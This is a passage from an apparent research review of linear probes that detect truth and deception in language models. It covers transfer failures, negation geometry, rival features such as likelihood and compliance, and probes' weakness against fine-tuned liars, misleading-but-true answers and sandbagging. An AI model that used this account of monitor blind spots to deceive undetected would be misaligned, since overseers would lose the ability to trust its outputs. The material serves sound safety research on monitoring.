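The values are medians, and 0.5 is chance level in every column. The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because of how the researchers selected the responses.

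On trained lies, the Apollo probe has an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it ranks a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy is almost exactly chance. The two scores differ because Cooney and colleagues had set the probe's threshold on ordinary requests, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. On the unrelated questions, the ranking itself was much worse.

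The drop could come from how the organisms came to lie or from what they lie about, since they differ from the prompted models in both. Cooney and colleagues separated these causes by giving unmodified models the original written instructions for the gender secret, which kept the lie the same without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The follow-up-question probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the organisms probably comes from the fine-tuning.

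The researchers trained new probes on each organism's own activations, so an outdated probe isn't the explanation. Fine-tuning also doesn't always disturb a truth direction. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction fitted once on the original Qwen3-32B and applied unchanged inside 15 models. On 200 new true and false statements, its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. However, plain statements are a much easier test than a trained denial, and even on them the direction detected only half the positive cases at a threshold allowing 1% false positives.

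### No general direction, or training data that are too narrow?

Poor transfer has two common explanations. The first is that the model has no general representation of truth, only separate ones for cities, sums, flattery and so on. The second is that the model has a general truth direction, but a probe trained on narrow data learns something else. Better training data can help only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

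Ying and colleagues trained one linear probe jointly on every kind of truth and lie they had, and it could sort them all. This is not strong support for the second explanation, because a probe can do that without any general direction. Suppose activations have three numbers. Factual truth changes only the first, flattery only the second, and hiding a secret only the third. A probe trained on facts has the direction (1, 0, 0) and does no better than chance on flattery. A probe trained on facts and flattery can use (1, 1, 0), which sorts both perfectly even though they share nothing, but it still does no better than chance on secrets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be sums of specific ones in this way.

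A better test is to train the probe on every kind of data but one, then try it on the one left out. Among the studies here, Liu and colleagues came closest to this with their three held-out tasks. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 70%, so something does carry over to new tasks, and the first explanation can't be complete. But 70% is still far below the near-perfect scores that probes get on data like their training data.

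Other evidence also points to the training data. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on negated statements, and these probes worked as well as probes did on the original statements, so the 2023 failures on negation came from the probes and not from information missing in the models. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, improved transfer without adding datasets. They had three small models answer trivia questions and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. With ordinary labels, a probe may learn that, for example, long answers are usually wrong. To prevent this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer then appears equally often with both labels, so the probe can't predict the label from the answer's length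 or style.

The table gives the AUROC with ordinary labels and then with the new ones. All the probes learned from TriviaQA questions only.

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.74 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | 0.62 → 0.73 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.57 |

For Gemma and Llama, the new labels lowered the score on familiar questions and raised it on new ones, as one would expect if the ordinary probes had relied on shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. The transferred scores are also modest, even though HaluEval and PopQA are also sets of factual questions. Bhandari and colleagues also tried their new probes one token earlier, on the last token of the answer, without the extra word.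 This worked for Gemma but was near chance for Llama and failed for Qwen, so the signal in those two models is general only in a limited sense.

More varied training data don't always help. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on the more varied data of Natarajan and colleagues, and its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Those data vary the wording of the instructions to be honest or deceptive, whereas Liu and colleagues varied the task. Narrow training data seem to explain much of the poor transfer between factual tasks. But nobody has yet shown that a probe trained on lies with one motive will work on lies with another, especially lies the model was trained to tell.

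### The case for specialised probes

Faced with the same difficulty, Natarajan and colleagues argue instead that an organisation should decide which kind of deception it fears and build a probe for that. They trained one probe for each of 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion, concealment and forgery, using a matching pair of prompts for each kind. On each of their ten test sets, at least one of these probes beat the standard one.

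The gains were largest where the standard probe scored lowest. On one part of MASK, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697. On a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, a probe for concealment raised the score from 0.518 to 0.657. But the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, and neither score would be high enough for a monitor.

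In a fairer experiment, the researchers generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds and decided in advance which probe should match it. The intended probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 test sets, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the standard probe on 12. These results give real but uneven support. Several test sets were easy for many of the probes, and the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, so the 16 probes don't each detect something different.

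Running several specialised probes together also increases false alarms, which the AUROC of each probe doesn't measure. If an organisation runs 16 of them and each wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, together they flag up to 16%. A small set aimed at a well-defined threat avoids most of these false alarms, but it can miss kinds of deception that nobody anticipated. A general probe with the scores reported so far also misses some kinds of deception, and its users may not know which ones.

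### Deception without a false statement

Even a perfect truth probe would not flag a reply that is true but misleading. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested whether models can deceive with such replies and whether truth probes detect the deception.

Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. The misleading answer to what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. Given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it 22 times, fewer than expected from random guessing.

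Berger then trained two versions of each truth probe, one on Azaria and Mitchell's bare statements and one on the same statements presented as replies to a question. Berger ran both versions on all three kinds of answer.

| Model | Training text | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
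| Mistral 7B | Statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | Dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |

The probes trained on bare statements missed about half of the misleading answers. Training and testing on dialogues raised the detection rate for all three models and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that a false statement is more recognisable as deceptive when it answers someone's question. The probes may also have been detecting answers that fit the question poorly, such as a remark about African predators in reply to a question about a hippopotamus. In that case, an innocent change of subject might also trigger them.

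A strict truth probe should not flag these misleading answers, because they aren't false. The dialogue-trained Mistral probe flagged more of them than lies, so it is poor at identifying falsehoods but may be more useful for detecting deception. A paper therefore has to state whether it is validating a truth probe or a deception detector before readers can tell whether 82% in that column is a success.

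## Testing on negated and compound statements

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value but leaves almost every word in place. A probe that responds mainly to the words will get the negated sentence wrong, even if it did well on new topics. Joining two statements with "and" or "or" is a similar test, because the truth of the whole depends on how the parts combine.

### Building the test sets

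Marks and Tegmark's datasets are the usual pattern, and most later studies reuse or extend them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fill a template with a right and a wrong ending, such as "The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam" and "The city of Hanoi is in Peru".
2. Insert "not" into both sentences and swap their labels.
3. Join pairs of affirmative statements with "It is the case both that ... and that ..." or "It is the case either that ... or that ...".
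4. Divide the facts, not the sentences, between the training and test sets, so that every sentence about Hanoi's location ends up on the same side.

After the second step, half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones are true, so the word "not" does not predict the label. In the third step, Marks and Tegmark drew the two clauses of each statement independently. If each clause were true half the time, only a quarter of the "and" statements would be true, and three quarters of the "or" statements. To make half of each kind true, they made each clause true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, in the "and" statements, since $(1/\sqrt{2})^2 = 1/2$, and with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 29%, in the "or" statements.

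Researchers often skip the fourth step. Marks and Tegmark's negated set repeats every city-country pair from the affirmative set with the label reversed, and they tested probes trained on one set on all of the other. A probe that has only memorised that "Hanoi" with "Vietnam" means "true" will misclassify "Hanoi is not in Vietnam", so it can score below chance without any problem specific to negation. Memorised pairs explain the transfer floor of 0.35 in *How High Is 0.6?*, where a linear classifier that had learned almost nothing stayed near chance, at 0.47.

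Memorisation doesn't explain every reversal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, wrote each fact in all four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false) and kept all four in the same cross-validation fold. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on new negated ones.

### Why the ranking reverses

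Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal with two directions in activation space. They approximate the activation $a$ of a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation of the dataset the statement belongs to, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both kinds of sentence. The second direction, $t_P$, does so only for affirmative statements and is reversed for negated ones.

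Suppose, for example, that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.5. After $\mu$ is subtracted, each statement has positions along $t_G$ and $t_P$. A mass-mean probe fitted on the affirmative statements has the direction (1, 1.5), and one fitted on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements has the direction (1, 0).

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | Position | Score, trained on affirmatives | Score, trained on both |
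|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi is in Vietnam (true) | +1 | +1 | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Hanoi is in Peru (false) | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Hanoi is not in Peru (true) | +1 | −1 | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Hanoi is not in Vietnam (false) | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The first probe ranks the negated statements backwards because the direction $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$ and outweighs it on those statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$, just as combining "larger than" and "smaller than" statements cancels a misleading feature.

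The right angle isn't essential. Affirmative statements separate along $t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_G - t_P$, and the product of these two directions is

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

On average, a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements therefore ranks negated statements correctly if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and backwards if $t_P$ is longer. With the invented lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is −0.38, close to the −0.415 that Vicidomini measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

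Adding a few negations to the training data may not be enough. With the same invented lengths, the mass-mean probe still ranks negated statements backwards unless they make up more than 28% of its training set. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, they made up about 3%. That test used a small neural network instead of a mass-mean probe, so the calculation applies only loosely, but it may partly explain why the extra sentences helped so little.

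In the last column of the table, the product $\tau p$ is +1 for both sentences that pair Hanoi with Vietnam and −1 for both that pair it with Peru, so $t_P$ could simply represent whether two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had already suggested such a feature, which they called "close association". The fit finds a direction that varies with $\tau p$, but it doesn't show what the model uses that direction for.

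Bürger and colleagues tested their account on six topics, including cities, inventors and the symbols of chemical elements, mainly with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. They fitted both directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Classifying by $t_G$ was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while classifying by $t_P$ worked on affirmative statements but got nearly every negated one wrong.

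They built a classifier called TTPD from $t_G$. It also estimates whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, because the two kinds need slightly different dividing lines. On held-out topics, its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for logistic regression trained on the same mixture and 82.3% for CCS. So a probe can handle "not" in familiar kinds of sentence without a special method, provided its training data include enough negations.

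### The model, the layer and the training data

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the failures on negation to the language models. They trained four kinds of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean, a support vector machine and a small neural network) on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

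| Language model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results on models from the chat version of Llama-2-13B upward. Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency comes from the language model and that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

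A threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A topic with an AUROC of 0.55 counts as much as one with 0.99, though a probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 55% of the time is almost useless. In the two-direction account, 0.5 is roughly the point at which $t_G$ becomes longer than $t_P$. The table therefore doesn't show where the ranking becomes reliable, only where it stops being reversed.

Bao and colleagues make a good case that the type of classifier matters little. But they always trained their probes on affirmative statements, so they couldn't measure the effect of the training data, which can be large. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe for LLaMA-2-13B reached 96% on negated Spanish translations after training on city statements and their negations. So a model that fails in one topic out of three by Bao and colleagues' count can still contain a direction that works for both affirmative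 and negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark's results also don't fit a simple trend with model size. Their mass-mean probe trained on affirmative city statements was 75% accurate on negated ones in the 13-billion-parameter model but only 37% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer may be one reason.

In April 2026, Poulis and colleagues tested their probes for single city facts, one for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on negated statements. The AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. On affirmative statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 on, so testing only on those would have given no reason to prefer a middle layer to layer 5.

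They also measured the share of truth-related variation along each of Bürger and colleagues' directions. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$. These shares grow with the square of a direction's length, so the formula above predicts that the ranking will change from reversed to correct near layer 12, which fits the recovery they observed.

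Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally the same. Layer 12 is also the one Bürger and colleagues chose for the Llama 3 model, because true and false statements were furthest apart there. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transition inside the model and isn't a universal property of truth directions. Bao and colleagues read their Llama-3.1-8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to the same transition, so their result on four topics out of six may depend as much on the layer as on the model.

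However, using a later layer does not guarantee that a probe will handle negation. Vicidomini's direction was still almost completely reversed at layer 14, about halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the probes that failed on negated facts in 2023 used the last nine layers of LLaMA 30b. Poulis and colleagues tested negation only on statements about cities, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. A researcher therefore has to run the negation test on each new model, at the layer the probe will actually use.

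Papers should report separate scores for affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini's two scores, 0.981 and 0.079, average 0.53, which would suggest that the probe had learned nothing, when it is in fact reliably wrong on half the data. *Social Priors*, which uses Bürger and colleagues' method, reports the two separately, and its general direction has an AUROC of 1.0 on each. Separate scores can hide a different fault, because a probe may rank the statements within each kind perfectly and still give true negated statements lower outputs than false affirmative ones. A third score, computed on both kinds together with a single threshold, would reveal this.

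### Statements with "and" and "or"

With Marks and Tegmark's probabilities, the compound statements have the following make-up:

| True clauses | Share of "and" statements | Label | Share of "or" statements | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | True | 9% | True |
| One | 41% | False | 41% | True |
| Neither | 9% | False | 50% | False |

The labels are balanced, but a probe can do well without combining the clauses correctly. A probe that depends only on the truth of the first clause classifies 79% of "and" statements and 79% of "or" statements correctly. A probe that counts the true clauses has a perfect AUROC on each set, even though it treats "and" and "or" the same way, because a true statement of either kind always contains more true clauses than a false statement of the same kind.

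The informative cases are those with exactly one true clause. A researcher can join the same two clauses with "and" to make a false statement and with "or" to make a true one, then measure the probe's accuracy across both kinds. A probe that only counts true clauses would treat both the same and do no better than chance.

The labels on the "or" statements are also a problem, because many people understand "either A or B" to exclude the case where both are true. The datasets label that case true, and it makes up about a sixth of the true "or" statements. Bürger and colleagues avoided this in five of their six topics by giving both clauses the same subject, as in a statement that Malacca is in either Malaysia or Vietnam, so that at most one clause can be true. A probe that reads only one clause would get 75% accuracy on these same-subject statements.

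Results are best for "and" statements. In the Poulis study, a probe trained on single affirmative statements transferred well to "and" statements at layer 25 of 32. On Llama-3.1-8B, all four probes tested by Bao and colleagues scored above 0.5 on every topic after training on affirmative and negated statements, but the compound statements contained facts from the training data.

On "or" statements, Bao and colleagues' probes also scored above 0.5 for all six topics, but they did notably worse than on "and" statements for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. The researchers suggest that "or" may be harder for the model to interpret.

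Bürger and colleagues report one average for the two kinds together. After training on affirmative and negated statements, TTPD reached 75.1%, logistic regression 70.2% and CCS 69.7%. These figures are well above chance, but a probe that perfectly classified just one clause would do at least as well, so they are weak evidence that the probes track the truth of the whole statement. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from a badly placed dividing line, which would not affect how the probes rank the statements. Adding compound statements to the training data improved the ranking only slightly.

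Probes transfer poorly when the model has to count. Poulis and colleagues' probes handled statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which is equivalent to an "and" statement. But a probe trained on these two-city lists had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained some usable information that the first probe missed. Even probes trained and tested on lists of the same length did worse once the lists had three cities, when checking two facts was no longer enough.

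Some failures on compound statements may come from the language model itself. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on choosing between pairs of everyday claims. When the claims were joined by "and", the model often chose a pair because one claim was very plausible, even though the other was implausible. With "or", it sometimes chose two implausible claims that merely fit the subject. According to *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), performance on this benchmark was best for "and", weaker for "or" and fell sharply for negated combinations. Before attributing a poor score on "or" statements to the probe, a researcher should check whether the model can judge those statements when prompted.

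### What a pass shows

If a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly, the feature it relies on must reverse when "not" is added. Close association between two names does not reverse this way, so a probe that passes this test cannot be relying mainly on that association.

Testing on negated statements is a much weaker check once the training data include them, because they are no longer a new kind of input. The 94% that Bürger and colleagues report shows that their probes transfer to new topics within the two kinds of sentence they were trained on, but not that they would work on "It is false that", "neither ... nor" or a double negative. A stricter test leaves one way of expressing the opposite out of the training data and then tests the probe on it.

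Bürger and colleagues trained probes on ordinary affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on number comparisons, which contain no "not". TTPD was 98% accurate on "larger than" and 97% accurate on "smaller than". Logistic regression averaged 90% and 87%, but its results varied by about 15 percentage points between training runs.

The two methods also differed in how well they detected the model's own lies. Bürger and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B-Instruct 52 short role-playing scenarios, half of them with a reason to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. TTPD detected 90% of the unambiguous lies and logistic regression 57%. The two had done equally well on negated statements, so those scores didn't predict which probe would be better at catching lies.

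TTPD's advantage is uncertain. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the main comparison covers only the 104 that were clearly true or clearly lies. On the 18 ambiguous lies, both methods were 68% accurate. The model also lied in most of the scenarios that gave it an incentive to, which left only six honest replies for checking whether the probes were detecting the lie or the incentive.

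Tests on negated and compound statements can't show whether a probe detects truth or common belief, because a probe for what most people believe would pass them all. Negated statements are more useful for checking whether a probe detects likely wording instead of truth, because a false negated sentence is often more probable as text than a true one.

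## Separating truth from features that go with it

After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which would make the sentence false. Researchers can create a similar conflict on purpose between truth and any other feature that a probe might be following:

1. Name a rival, meaning a feature that goes with truth in the training data and that the model probably represents.
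2. Build examples in which truth and the rival disagree, and measure the rival to confirm that they do.
3. Freeze the probe, run it on these examples and see which of the two its scores follow.

If truth and the rival feature disagree in every example, an AUROC near 1 means that the probe's ranking follows truth, and an AUROC near 0 means that it follows the rival. In either case, the other feature may still affect the scores. Suppose a probe adds 3 points for a true statement and 2 for a likely one, and subtracts the same amounts for false and unlikely ones. True but unlikely statements score 1 and false but likely ones score −1, so the AUROC is perfect. When truth and likelihood agree, true statements score 5 and false ones score −5. The conflict therefore reduces the gap from 10 points to 2, which a little noise could erase.

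Farquhar and colleagues inserted features that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as a random word or Alice's opinion. The features below are harder to notice because ordinary training data already contain them.

### Likely text

Likelihood is the obvious feature that a probe might detect instead of truth, since a language model's basic task is to predict likely text. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely likelihood tracks truth in their datasets by correlating the statements' truth labels with the log probabilities that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them.

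| Statements | Correlation between truth and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 |

They also trained probes on text that is neither true nor false. LLaMA-13B wrote passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely one. One unlikely passage is a programming question that ends with "I have installed python 3.7 together". Probes trained on 10,000 such passages did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some datasets where truth and likelihood conflict.

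The failure of these probes is weaker evidence than the success of the truth probes, because the passages differ only in how likely their last token is, and a model may represent the likelihood of a whole statement differently. But the mass-mean probe could not have reached 96% on negated Spanish translations by following likelihood.

Likelihood can also be confused with truth in conversations, where the model writes the text itself. Von Klinski and colleagues compared honest answers from a model acting as an assistant with false answers from the same model playing a persona. Although the model chose each answer under the corresponding prompt, the honest answer was the more likely of the two in 83% of pairs on average. The share ranged from 62% for a chemist who believes in phlogiston to 94% for a Nazi governor of New York. A detector that measured only likelihood would therefore appear fairly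 good at detecting lies.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Those answers come from the broadest test of rival features so far, which von Klinski and colleagues published in September 2026. They collected 8,916 on-policy responses, two for each of 1,486 questions from each of three models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The study uses 15 personas. Five could exist today, such as a flat-earther, five are fictional, such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and five are historical, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the earth travels around the sun. The prompts describe the persona but don't say how to answer the questions, so the models produced the falsehoods themselves.

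The shared-persona control puts both answers after the same persona prompt, so the system prompt no longer gives a clue to which answer is true. But it also reverses two other features. When a model plays a flat-earther, the true answer is the less likely text and breaks the instruction to play the part. Any of these changes could lower the score, so the researchers built separate tests for likelihood, compliance and a third possible explanation, the persona's beliefs.

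| Rival | Prompt | True answer | False answer | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz that gives points for wrong answers, with 16 rounds already played, nearly all answered wrongly; then "Is 11 a prime number?" | Yes | No | 200 |
| Persona belief | Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13; the reply may agree with her or not | 42 | 13 | 200 |
| Compliance | "What is 7+6?", with an instruction to answer in square brackets | (13) | [11] | 400 |

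Some of the compliance prompts ask for round brackets instead, so the shape of the brackets alone doesn't reveal the label. For the likelihood test, the researchers confirmed that the false answer was more probable in all 100 pairs. But a probe could pass this test just by checking whether the reply matches the correct answer, which the prompt states in every round.

They tested a new probe and eight earlier ones, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe and five of the earlier ones.

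| Training data | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: factual statements and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Factual statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat: replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
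| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

When each answer has its own prompt, the five earlier probes look about equally good. Under the shared persona prompt, two of them fall below chance. On the compliance test, all five tend to score a wrong sum in the correct brackets higher than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. The self-description probe was the only earlier probe that passed on Llama, and its direction is already reversed.

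Supplied text alone doesn't explain the shared-persona failures. The true answers were the supplied text in that test, so von Klinski and colleagues also put both answers under the ordinary assistant prompt, which makes the false answers the supplied text instead. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991 and the honesty-instruction probe's from 0.438 to 0.819. These high scores are no evidence that a probe is reliable, because the rival features agree with truth again in this version.

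It is less clear whether the three named rivals explain the failures. If they did, probes that fail the rival tests should also fail under the shared persona. But the DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on compliance and still reached 0.901 with the personas, while the "Did you lie?" probe passed two of the three tests and did far worse with the personas. The model may represent obeying a rule about brackets differently from staying in character.

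### What the new probe's scores are worth

The new probe is trained on the usual true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, their negations, and examples about chemical symbols. In the chemical-symbol examples, the researchers use a system prompt that requires the answer "No" to every question, and the user asks, for instance, whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers supply both replies and label "Yes" as honest. This true reply disobeys the instruction, and the models give it a probability of less than 1%.

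The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are partly a result of the training data, because truth already opposed both features in a third of it. The scores mainly confirm that the training worked and that its effect carries over to quizzes and brackets. Von Klinski and colleagues say these results shouldn't be surprising.

The score of 0.976 is more informative because the training data contained no personas and no free-form answers about phrenology or the Moon landing. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers built the probe in stages, starting with one trained on bare statements.

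| Version of the probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | Both under the persona prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Bare statements, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same with forced wrong answers | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the personas came from reading a different token, a change unrelated to separating truth from rival features. The forced answers added about 0.09. They seem to have mattered more on the Gemma models, where, under the shared persona prompt, the chat version without them scored 0.668 and 0.215 and the new probe scored 0.900 and 0.988.

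The persona data are not a wholly independent test, because the researchers designed the probe in response to what they had found on those data. The probe is also weakest on fictional worlds. For the British wizard from *Harry Potter* it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3, perhaps because the models know such worlds in so much detail that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. On Gemma 3 the DolusChat probe did better overall, scoring 0.934.

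Sturgeon and colleagues studied persona belief differently, by keeping truth fixed and varying only the belief. They compared false statements that a historical character would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When the model was prompted to play the character, truth-probe scores fell less for the accepted falsehoods than for the rejected ones, for all 15 characters. The probe's output thus depends partly on something other than present-day truth. That could be the character's belief, but the researchers acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead. For example, a prompt to play Darwin also makes a claim about the aether more likely to appear in the text.

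### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

Compliance is hardest to separate from truth when a probe is trained only on situations in which the model is supposed to be truthful. Jayabahu worked out the consequences using the secret-bit game, in which the model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. If $t$ is the true bit and $a$ is the prescribed answer, then $a = t$ with allies and $a = 1 - t$ with rivals.

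On ally conversations, fitting a probe to predict $t$ therefore gives the same probe as fitting one to predict $a$. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival conversations, reading it as a truth probe and reading it as a prescribed-answer probe lead to opposite predictions. AUROC compares pairs of trials, here one with $t = 1$ and one with $t = 0$, and scoring the same probe against $a$ uses the same pairs but counts the opposite outcome as the success. With ties counted as half,

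$$\text{AUROC}(t) + \text{AUROC}(a) = 1.$$

The probe's scores of 0.006 and 0.994 are therefore a single finding. This rule follows from the labels, so no experiment could break it, but it doesn't determine which of the two scores will be high. Two models that Jayabahu trained on the same game learned to give rivals a constant answer instead of the opposite one. In those models, the ally-trained probes still ranked the truth well above chance, at 0.815 and 0.969.

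Training on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label throughout, fixes this and raised the AUROC from 0.006 to 1.000. A linear probe can't achieve this by combining the prescribed answer with the listener's role, because a higher prescribed answer would have to raise the probe's output for allies and lower it for rivals. The probe has to use something closer to the bit itself. It also couldn't succeed by predicting the letter the model was about to reply with, because the letter's meaning changed on every trial.

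Many deception probes have a related problem, since their labels record whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest prompt and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and the game calls for a lie, that label matches actual lying at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_h) + d_d\right].$$

The more reliably a model obeys instructions to lie or tell the truth, the harder it is to separate lying from the instruction to lie in the data. In one control, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state any value, so they couldn't be lies, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart.

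### Refitted and frozen probes

Refitting a probe for each condition can also produce a misleading inversion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Probes trained separately on the ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival conversations. But a single frozen probe, trained under one wording and applied to the other 14, never scored below 0.875, so the low scores from the refitted probes are not good evidence that some wordings make the model hide the truth.

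For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified unseen ally conversations perfectly, so the usual validation would not have favoured either. How often the model deceived rivals doesn't explain the spread in the refitted probes' scores. Under two of the wordings, it deceived them 80.3% and 80.5% of the time, and the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080 respectively.

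Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. When the model had to infer the bit from a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, frozen probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on one model, while refitted ones reached 1.000. A paper that compares prompts or checkpoints should report both frozen and refitted results.

The inferred bit also addresses the worry that a probe only reads a copy of the prompt. For example, the prompt states that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. On Gemma-2-9B, probes for the inferred bit stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4, so the model evidently has to compute the inferred bit first. However, none of the tested models reliably deceived rivals when it had to infer the bit. The most striking result, a near-zero score on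 a model that always lies to rivals, therefore comes from the stated version.

These results all come from a game with one-token answers, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the low scores in other papers. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

### The model's own verdict

A probe may also be detecting the model's own judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer maths questions and questions about film actors eight times each, and kept one correct and one wrong answer per question. Lu then asked each model whether each of the two answers was correct, discarded hesitant judgements, and sorted the rest into four groups.

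| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

Most training sets consist largely of groups A and D, where correctness and the verdict agree. The difference between those groups' mean activations is the sum of two parts:

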